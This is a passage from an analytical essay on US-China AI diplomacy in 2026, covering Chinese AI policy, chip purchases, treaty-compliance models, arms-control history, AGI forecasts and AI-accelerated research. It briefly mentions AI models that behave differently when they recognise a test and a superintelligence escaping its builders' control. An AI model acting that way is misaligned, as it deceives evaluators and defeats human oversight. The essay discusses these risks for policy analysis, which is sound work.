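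Z.AI, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set in advance. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a voluntary framework with warning levels for dangers including biological weapons and loss of control.

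Some Chinese companies also say they are aiming for superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AI matching human abilities would be only a starting point and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. American advocates of a lead did not invent this ambition, although a company's stated goal does not show that China has a national programme to pursue it.

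Safety practice in the labs is only indirect evidence of what Beijing wants. The Chinese government could make Baidu wait for months, so it could also make labs test their models for biological weapons risks. If it worried mainly about catastrophe, it would probably have started with those tests instead of with political content. By that reasoning, though, Washington doesn't want limits either. The Fudan analysts point out that in its executive order of June 2026, the White House preferred voluntary partnerships to mandatory approval.

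### What the state pays for

China's main AI policy promotes adoption. The AI+ programme, which the State Council issued in August 2025, aims to raise use of AI agents and smart devices above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. Its headline targets measure how widely people use AI, and none requires China to build the most capable model.

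The state also spends heavily on chips. The third round of its national chip fund, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. A national AI fund set up in early 2025 had about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. By comparison, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites Stanford's finding that private investment in AI is about 23 times as large in the United States as in China. The two funds understate China's total spending, because state banks, local governments and large technology companies also pay for much of its AI. Even so, these figures don't look like the budget of a government that puts reaching superintelligence first above everything else.

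China's reluctance to buy American chips is more revealing. The same Fudan analysis cites a Reuters report that the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or as many as 750,000 in total. If they could all work together, that many chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days. By late May Nvidia had delivered none. Six months later US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still spoke of a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

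If China's leaders expected superintelligence within two years and believed that whoever built it first would dominate the world, they would have had good reason to take the chips and worry about dependence later. Beijing seems to care more about its own chip industry, which supplied over 41 per cent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025. But there are other explanations for the missing orders. The chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which the Fudan analysts say raised fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. Chinese companies could also rent better chips abroad until the rules changed in November. The missing orders are therefore only moderate evidence against a race.

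On the other side, a 2017 national plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Anthropic says the People's Liberation Army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. China could also have a secret project that public budgets would not reveal. But the military examples show the government using existing AI, which it would do whether or not it was in a national race to superintelligence. The public evidence fits a programme of rapid adoption and self-reliance better than such a race.

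A leader who sees AI as something like electricity has no reason to rush towards superintelligence, but also no strong reason to sign an agreement against it. Such a leader might still accept MIRI's limits, because China is behind and a freeze would stop the United States from getting further ahead. People in China could also keep using existing models, which is much of what AI+ needs. But MIRI's restrictions on chip research would hurt the industry that Beijing has spent most to build.

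### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on the risks of AI and how to govern it in Geneva on 14 May 2024. That November in Lima, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Analysts at Fudan regard this affirmation as a milestone. But after Trump took office in early 2025, the governments never scheduled the second round of talks.

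When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Trump said afterwards that they had talked about possibly working together on guardrails. Bessent described a narrower aim, a protocol on best practices to stop "non-state actors" from getting hold of powerful models. This would protect both governments from terrorists and criminals without restricting what either could build. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals of any kind and no change in the underlying competition.

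The first discussion of AI under the new arrangement took place as part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced it on 24 September. Bessent leads for the United States on both AI and trade. This gives the talks a senior sponsor, but it also means that AI safety is negotiated alongside tariffs, and either side could trade it for something else.

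A stronger agreement might have seemed possible at the time of the Washington summit. Earlier in September, Amodei had announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development, while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman had also scaled back development at OpenAI. But Trump played down the need to slow AI and told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins".

The two governments settled for a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another meeting in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that they did not make clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis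 communications.

The two sides described even this modest result differently. The White House said both had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. Anyone who read only the American version might wrongly think the two countries had opened talks on superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

Before the third summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

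On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met, Bessent announced they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He said AI should not be allowed to act autonomously in "major military actions". This would extend the nuclear statement of 2024 to a much wider range of weapons. But Xinhua's report of the meeting mentions only human control of AI in general, not military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The word "involved" covers both a commander who approves a list of targets drawn up by AI and one who spends an hour checking each target.

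None of the outcomes that the two governments announced in 2026 limits the size of a training run, the number of chips or the abilities of a model. Neither country accepted inspections. They set no test result that would make both pause, and no penalty for breaking a promise. They have therefore not made a binding agreement about AI, as the term is defined here.

Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne's report suggests that they will discuss tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

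### How Chinese analysts see American motives

American sceptics suspect that China wants talks to gain time, and many Chinese commentators suspect the United States of something similar. Asia Times reported that, before the Washington summit, Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. They expected more restrictions, which they thought would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

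Fudan's analysts of the Beijing summit paid close attention to Bessent's statement that the United States could discuss AI with China because it was in the lead, and that it would put American best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". They concluded that Washington wanted to keep its lead, center the talks on criminals and terrorists, and write the rules for everyone else. This is a fair reading of what Bessent said, and it is similar to how Anthropic describes its own better scenario.

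Their colleagues are just as suspicious of American companies. They point out that Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing on 1 June 2026, published its pause proposal on 4 June and released two new models on 9 June. They also cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent engineers to help a US intelligence agency design offensive cyber operations. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) adds that Amodei proposed banning fully autonomous weapons only for domestic use, which would leave Americans free to use them against foreigners.

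A Chinese official who shared this suspicion would see a proposal to stop AI development as an attempt to keep China in second place. Such an official would find evidence of danger harder to dismiss if it came from Chinese labs rather than from Anthropic.

The Fudan analysts call chips the most important and easily checked test of whether either side is sincere about AI talks. They want Washington to offer fair access to its chips, the concession that supporters of a democratic lead are least willing to make.

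### First steps or cheap talk?

The hopeful reading is that governments that have never cooperated on AI have to start with something small. MIRI's own suggested route to a treaty begins with hotlines. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, proposed at an event there in October that the two countries start with limited exchanges about worrying incidents and expand them over time. He also thought it mattered that China's top leaders had given their approval, because Chinese officials could now talk. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted the two countries to compare ways of testing for loss of control, including in models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Comparing these methods could make AI safer in both countries even if they never agreed on a limit.

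On a sceptical reading, China loses nothing by talking and may gain something. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Xi wanted to extend the trade truce, buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He thought the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the data needed for such negotiations.

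So far there is little sign that the talks have weakened export controls. The report of H200 approvals coincided with the Beijing summit, but Washington had already made such sales possible in January. In November, the Commerce Department moved to restrict the renting of chips abroad three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said after the meeting that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy. Washington might have acted sooner or gone further without the talks, but they did not prevent new controls altogether, if that was what Beijing hoped for.

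China's willingness to accept binding limits on AI is largely untested. The sceptics are right that it has given up nothing important, but neither has the United States, and the published outcomes contain no sign that the Americans asked China for a cap on AI. Amodei's second-hand account of a delegation that found little Chinese interest in safety predates the 2026 talks. Chinese leaders' statements are too vague to settle the matter, but the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that Beijing wants to keep AI controllable, avoid dependence on the United States and have a say in any global rules.

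A proposal demanding real concessions would reveal more about what Chinese leaders want than another statement about human control. Washington could propose that both countries test their most capable models for the same dangers and exchange the results, or that both report serious accidents at their labs within a fixed number of days. Either proposal would embarrass Chinese companies that publish no safety results and require American companies to share information with a rival. A Chinese refusal would strengthen the case for building a lead, if Washington had been willing to accept the same terms.

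## Would either government keep an agreement it had signed?

Whether a government keeps an agreement depends in large part on what it could gain by cheating and what it could lose if caught. People who expect China to cheat on a treaty like MIRI's often point out that its government is secretive and answers to no independent court or free press. Those traits matter, but governments of every kind have kept some agreements and broken others.

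### A simple model of cheating

Let *G* be what a government gains by cheating undetected, *S* what it loses if others catch it, and *p* the chance that they do. If complying is worth 0, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pS* on average. Complying is at least as good as cheating when *p* is at least *G*/(*G* + *S*). If the gain is 10 and the loss is 5, inspectors would need at least a two-thirds chance of catching a violation.

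| Gain from undetected cheating (*G*) | Loss if caught (*S*) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 100 | 5 | 95% |
| 100 | 200 | 33% |
| −10 | 5 | None |

A heavy penalty for cheating can make up for weak inspections, but if the prize is large, even good inspectors might not be enough. This is the situation in the third row. Anthropic warned in its June report, as quoted by Goldstein, that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because a developer that carried on while others paused could take the lead.

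Only detection in time counts towards *p*, so a government's incentives can change during an agreement. In the example based on Gan's catch-up times, the chance of timely detection fell from 86 to 62 per cent over the first two years of a pause. A government deterred only by a chance of at least two-thirds would have reason to comply at first but to cheat two years later, even if its leaders hadn't changed.

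### When cheating is not worth it

The last row of the table describes a government that would not want to cheat even if nobody was watching. Suppose its leaders think a superintelligence would escape its builders' control with probability *q*. They value success at *V* and losing control at −*L*, so *G* = (1 − *q*)*V* − *qL*. *G* is negative when *q* is greater than *V*/(*V* + *L*). If losing control would be nine times as bad as success would be good, leaders who put the risk above 10 per cent would do better to comply.

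Scher and colleagues reason similarly when they predict that world leaders who understood the danger would find the will to stop. But this reasoning works only if a government can avoid the disaster by complying. Chinese leaders who expected an American lab to build a superintelligence anyway would face the danger whatever they did, and they might prefer to trust their own engineers. Each government would have to believe in the danger and believe that the other did too. Inspections would still help by reassuring each side that the other had stopped. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to suspect each other of hiding chips, and they warn that this suspicion could undermine the agreement. They also foresee that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret foreign project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves.

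Fear of superintelligence would also do little to prevent smaller breaches. A model slightly above the training ceiling might be very good at finding flaws in a rival's software and almost certain not to escape. A government would gain from training it, and would gain again from going slightly further. Because nobody knows which step would be the last safe one, a government that sincerely feared superintelligence could still move towards it through a series of small breaches.

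### What the model leaves out

The model treats a government as one person, but agencies and companies sometimes break a country's promises without asking its leaders. In the mid-1990s, a few years after China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a Chinese state-owned company sold Pakistan's nuclear programme about 5,000 ring magnets, parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The United States decided against sanctions because it had no evidence that the Chinese government had approved the sale, and China promised in 1996 not to help nuclear facilities that were closed to international inspectors. An AI lab could break an agreement without its government's approval, and officials would find an unauthorised training run harder to notice than a shipment of magnets.

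Governments also misjudge each other. In February 2026 the American official Thomas DiNanno accused China of carrying out secret nuclear tests. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the 1996 test ban treaty. According to The Washington Times (2026), a seismic station in Kazakhstan detected the alleged explosion in 2020, though some arms control experts questioned the evidence. Space War reported that China called the allegations "outright lies" and a pretext for new American tests.

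If China is innocent, it has suffered some of the penalty for cheating without the gain. False accusations weaken the reason to comply. If a government that obeys the rules has a chance *f* of being punished anyway, complying is the better choice only when the chance of detection, *p*, is at least (*G* + *fS*)/(*G* + *S*). In the first example, a 20 per cent chance of false punishment would raise that minimum from 67 to 73 per cent. The increase is modest there but grows with the size of the penalty, so very harsh penalties are risky when the evidence is ambiguous.

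Countries outside an agreement can also affect whether its signatories keep it. Two governments might both want to keep it until a third country began to overtake them.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans its members from developing, making or keeping biological weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

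The Soviet Union helped to bring the Biological Weapons Convention into force in 1975 and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme at about the same time. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The U.S. government formally reported the violation to Congress in 1984, but Moscow did not admit that the programme had existed until President Boris Yeltsin confirmed it in 1992. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) concludes that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the programme and still has one.

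The Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is the strongest historical case for the sceptics. A dictatorship ran a huge illegal programme for about two decades, despite foreign suspicion. The treaty's history also shows how much incentives matter. President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because his advisers thought germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Soviet leaders saw a great deal to gain from such weapons and kept them. Neither country faced inspections. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, a mistake that inspectors could have corrected.

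### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The Soviet Union behaved very differently under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987. The two countries promised to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 with each other's inspectors watching. Soviet inspectors lived beside a missile plant in Utah, and Americans lived beside one in the Russian town of Votkinsk, to check what left each plant.

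The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty provided for 13 years of inspections, which ended in 2001. According to US intelligence, Russia had secretly begun developing a banned cruise missile by the mid-2000s. In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, and in 2019 the Trump administration withdrew from it. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violations.

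The timing fits the model, because the alleged cheating began after the inspectors had left. But the United States found the missile without them. It then spent five years trying to persuade Russia to give the missile up, and Russia deployed it anyway. Detection achieved little because the penalty was too small. Five years would be far too long for an AI agreement, because a country could finish a forbidden training run in weeks.

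China, which never joined the treaty, also weakened it by building many missiles of the kind the United States and Russia had given up. American officials cited those missiles as another reason to leave.

### The 2015 understanding on commercial cyber theft

In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets over the internet to help its own companies. They did not ban ordinary spying or set up inspections. The United States relied on its intelligence agencies and private security companies to trace attacks.

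The United States had made the threat of penalties believable before it reached a cyber agreement with China in 2015. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, and officials had signalled before Xi's visit that they were preparing sanctions. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported that the number of intrusions it could trace to China had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. Much of the fall came before the agreement, and some hackers may have learned to hide better. In November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China had gone back on the agreement.

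Both camps can cite this case, because China appears to have changed its behaviour under pressure, on a matter worth a lot of money to its companies, but for at most a few years. By 2018 the two countries were in a trade war and Chinese exports already faced tariffs, so China had less to lose by offending Washington. An AI agreement would face the same problem if its penalties depended on the general state of relations. A specific penalty, such as losing access to foreign chips, would be more reliable, provided the United States had not already imposed it for other reasons.

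### China's record on weapons treaties

China's record on nuclear proliferation has been better since it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1992 than before. It helped Pakistan towards a bomb in the 1980s, and the ring magnet sale to Pakistan came soon after it joined. In 2025 the U.S. State Department discussed concerns under the treaty about Burma, Iran, North Korea and Syria, but not China. But the treaty is fairly easy for China to keep. As one of the five recognised nuclear powers, China must not help other countries get the bomb and must negotiate in good faith about disarmament, but the treaty sets no limit on its own arsenal.

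The Chemical Weapons Convention requires more of China because it lets foreign inspectors into Chinese factories. China's State Council Information Office, in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), counts 701 on-site inspections by the end of 2024, or about 25 a year since China joined in 1997. Of these, 508 were at civilian industrial sites. This is good evidence that Beijing can accept regular inspections of commercial buildings when other countries accept them too, though a data centre full of AI chips would be more sensitive than a chemical plant.

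Inspectors can count tanks of chemicals more easily than they can judge research. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, from the Arms Control Association, reported that in 2022 the United States could not determine whether China had fully met its obligations, because Chinese scientists were studying toxins and drug-like agents with possible military uses. An AI agreement that restricted both chips and research would probably face the same difficulty.

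The doubts are more serious under the Biological Weapons Convention. The State Department believes China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, which would mean several years of cheating after it joined in 1984. China has filed reports under the convention every year since 1989 without ever mentioning such a programme. The Washington Times (2022) reported that Chinese officials had refused for the second year in a row to meet their American counterparts about these concerns.

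The State Department accuses Russia and North Korea of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but reports only "concerns" about China. It says it lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated its old biological weapons programme. China says it has always complied with the convention, and it supports a new protocol with binding verification. The United States withdrew from negotiations on such a protocol in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of its drug companies and biodefence work. If inspections of biological laboratories had begun then, today's accusations would be easier to settle.

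On nuclear weapons, China is much less open. The State Council Information Office argues that nuclear transparency should be voluntary, and that transparency about "intentions and policies" matters most in practice. Transparency about intentions would be no use in an AI agreement, because it would not show inspectors how many chips are in a building. Governments with smaller arsenals often treat secrecy as protection, and China, which has much less compute than the United States, might want to keep its data centres secret for the same reason.

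China has kept some demanding promises and probably broken others, and much of its record is uncertain. It has complied better where inspectors visited. Chip smuggling is weaker evidence against it than people sometimes suggest, because China never agreed to the American export controls. The AI understandings of 2026 do not yet provide evidence either way, because they contain no obligation precise enough to test.

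### America's record

The State Department's report also finds that the United States fully complied with all its arms control obligations in 2024. This is a self-assessment, as is Beijing's in its white paper. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition for offering little evidence against other countries while the Trump administration was dismantling arms control agreements.

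Still, outsiders have checked some American promises. The United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in July 2023, and international inspectors verified it. The work finished 11 years after the final deadline, but it continued under five presidents of both parties even though it was expensive and unglamorous.

Beijing has more reason to worry that Washington would leave an agreement openly. The table lists four that it has left since 2002.

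| Agreement | Who approved it for the United States | US exit | Was the other side complying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Senate | 2002 | Washington did not claim a current breach |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | President | 2018 | Yes, according to international inspectors |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Senate | 2019 | No, according to the United States and its allies |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992), on surveillance flights | Senate | 2020 | No, according to the United States |

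The three treaties allowed members to withdraw after giving notice, so these exits were legal, and in two cases Washington had a serious complaint about Russia. The Iran deal is a more troubling precedent. Iran accepted close inspection and limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the main limits. President Trump withdrew anyway in 2018 and restored the sanctions, and a year later Iran began to exceed the limits. China had helped negotiate the deal, so its diplomats saw firsthand that a country could comply and still lose what it had been promised.

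The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, the same week that the United States accused China of secret nuclear tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *US accuses China of secret nuclear testing*. An American official said that Washington was not abandoning arms control and wanted a better agreement, but no new treaty was in place.

### Why Beijing might doubt Washington

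A president cannot easily commit the United States for long. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote, or 67 if all 100 vote. In 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48. The United States is accusing China of violating that treaty, which both countries have signed but neither has ratified, so it does not fully bind either of them.

The American system makes treaties hard to enter but easy to leave. Obama avoided the Senate by making the Iran deal a political commitment, which his successor could then abandon on his own authority. Senate approval would not have made the deal safe, because presidents also left the missile treaties without asking the Senate. The Supreme Court has never decided whether they need to ask.

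Elections also make it harder for the United States to keep an agreement. It joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. A 20-year AI halt would have to last through five presidential elections. China has no competitive elections, but Xi is 73, and a successor might also change policy.

An American exit would be especially dangerous for China because the United States has more chips, which would give it the advantage if both countries stopped and then started again. MIRI's draft would require a departing country to give up its large clusters before leaving, but a president who had decided to race would have little reason to obey that clause, and foreign inspectors could not make American soldiers enforce it.

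Congress could make it harder for a president to leave an AI agreement. In 2023 it passed a law that forbids a president to withdraw from NATO without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or a new act of Congress. It could pass a similar law for an AI agreement, and could put the training limits into American law so that companies would still have to obey them after a change of president. Nobody has tested the NATO law in court, and a later Congress could repeal the AI laws, but they would still give Beijing more assurance than a signature alone.

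The main worry about China is that its secrecy would hide cheating, while the United States is more likely to withdraw openly after an election or a dispute. Inspections help with hidden cheating but do almost nothing to prevent an open withdrawal. Most writing on AI agreements concentrates on inspections, and a Chinese negotiator might reasonably complain that this addresses only American fears.

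### Would authoritarian countries simply carry on?

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that if democracies stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop when the technology is so valuable and there is no real means of enforcement. In the model's terms, he thinks the gain from cheating is very large and the expected penalty very small.

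The argument that China would break an agreement is mainly about incentives, so it also applies to democracies. If AI is worth so much that no penalty could deter Beijing, a penalty probably would not deter Washington either. Amodei might answer that American courts, journalists and employees would expose a secret project. They would probably make such a project riskier, but they did not stop the United States from leaving the Iran nuclear deal.

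The usual reply to Amodei is that arms control exists for countries that distrust each other. The United States has never needed a treaty to limit the missiles it and Britain might fire at each other, but it negotiated several with the Soviet Union while the two were preparing for nuclear war. The first START treaty, signed in 1991 after nine years of intermittent talks, limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Such treaties can survive cheating. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Moscow admitted the breach six years later and took the radar down.

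That history shows that dictatorships sometimes keep agreements with their rivals. It is less reassuring about China, which has never signed a treaty with the United States to limit nuclear weapons. When American officials called for three-way talks with Russia in 2026, a Chinese diplomat described the demand as "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible" because China has far fewer weapons, according to Newsday. Trump raised "denuclearization" with Xi in May but said China made no commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026).

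Nuclear treaties could also tolerate some failure. The treaty published with If Anyone Builds It credits the NPT, which has 191 members, with keeping the number of nuclear powers down. India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining, and North Korea left and built one too, but the NPT is still a success by most standards. A few dozen hidden warheads would hardly have mattered when each superpower had thousands. If a single secret project could produce a superintelligence, an AI agreement with the same rate of failure would be a disaster. This is a better argument against relying on the nuclear precedents than the claim that China would never comply. It is also a reason to set limits low enough that a cheat would have to far exceed them to do serious harm.

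Amodei makes one exception to his scepticism. He thinks countries might agree on measures to stop AI from helping people make biological weapons, since "Even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". He cites the existing bans on such weapons as precedent, although the Soviet Union broke the main one. His reason is stronger than his precedent, because a government gains nothing when terrorists start an epidemic. The same reasoning would apply to superintelligence if a government expected to lose control of it. Xi's public calls to keep AI under human control don't show whether he expects to lose control of it.

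## Is there enough time to negotiate an agreement or to build a lead?

Even if both governments were willing to keep an agreement, they would need time to negotiate it and set up inspections. A lead long enough to allow a serious pause would also take time to build. Whether there is time for either depends on how soon AI becomes dangerously capable. In 2026, several prominent forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier.

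### When powerful AI might arrive

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which could still fall short of superintelligence. Earlier that year he gave a range of three to five years, though news outlets disagree about his previous estimates.

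Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, also forecasts an easier milestone, "minimal AGI", which could do the mental tasks that most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reported that he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. On 25 November 2026 he gave minimal AGI a provisional 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. If the rest of his forecast still holds, full AGI would probably come in the early 2030s, a few years after Hassabis's date for something very similar.

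The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has shorter timelines. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the group's dates. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A superhuman AI researcher here means AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given such AI only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

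Their simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly and accept that they may have made modelling errors. The biggest reason for the change was a single report about one company, so the forecast could move back just as fast.

However, people who doubt short timelines have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the advances they predicted within six months generally took six to 18 months. Eighteen months is too short to show who can forecast well three or five years ahead, but these results are a reason to take dates such as 2028 seriously.

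### How much AI speeds up AI research

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat too high.

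AI is strongest at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to make the training code for a small AI model run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

Deciding what to try next is harder. Anthropic asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 points where its researchers had gone off course. Another Claude model judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. But in 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

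Overall progress speeds up by much less than the code figures, because the slow parts of the work limit the overall speed. If AI made half of a project eight times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the project would take 56 per cent of the original time, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

The best outside estimate, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is close to that. METR, which evaluates AI models, had staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the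 current acceleration. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included all developers.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate. A factor of two is still a reasonable working figure for Anthropic, though probably too high for the whole field. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

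### How long treaties take

| Agreement | Negotiations began | Signed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial nuclear test ban | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 |
| START | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 |
| Montreal Protocol, on the ozone layer | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 |

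Negotiations that began today would finish around the start of 2033 at the pace of the INF talks, or in 2036 at the pace of START. Either date would be too late under most of the forecasts above.

Drafting took up only part of that time. Soviet negotiators broke off both sets of missile talks in late 1983, when new American missiles arrived in Europe, and did not return until 1985. After it was signed, START took more than three years to enter into force, largely because the Soviet Union collapsed. Governments that badly wanted a deal could have moved faster.

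The 1963 test ban shows how a stalled negotiation can finish quickly. The talks were stuck on inspections for almost five years. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered three. That July, American, British and Soviet negotiators left out underground tests, which seemed to require inspections, and settled the rest in ten days. Each side could detect tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space from outside the other's territory. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened the leaders nine months earlier, and the public was worried about radioactive fallout. The treaty was also easy to accept because it let all three countries keep testing underground, which they did.

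The Montreal Protocol took nine months to negotiate, but governments had prepared for it. Scientists had warned since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer, and governments had signed a general convention on ozone in March 1985. Two months later, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986. The original protocol required rich countries only to halve their use by the late 1990s. It gave poorer countries ten extra years and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

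AI has some of the same advantages. Few companies make the chips, and the largest training runs are the easiest to detect. But a company that gave up frontier models would have nothing comparable to the CFC substitutes DuPont expected to sell. Like the test ban, a quick AI agreement would probably leave out whatever was hardest to inspect, such as research and small clusters. Progress would then continue in those areas, as nuclear testing did underground.

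The two governments have not moved quickly. More than two years passed between their first official talks on AI, in May 2024, and the next.

### How long inspections take to set up

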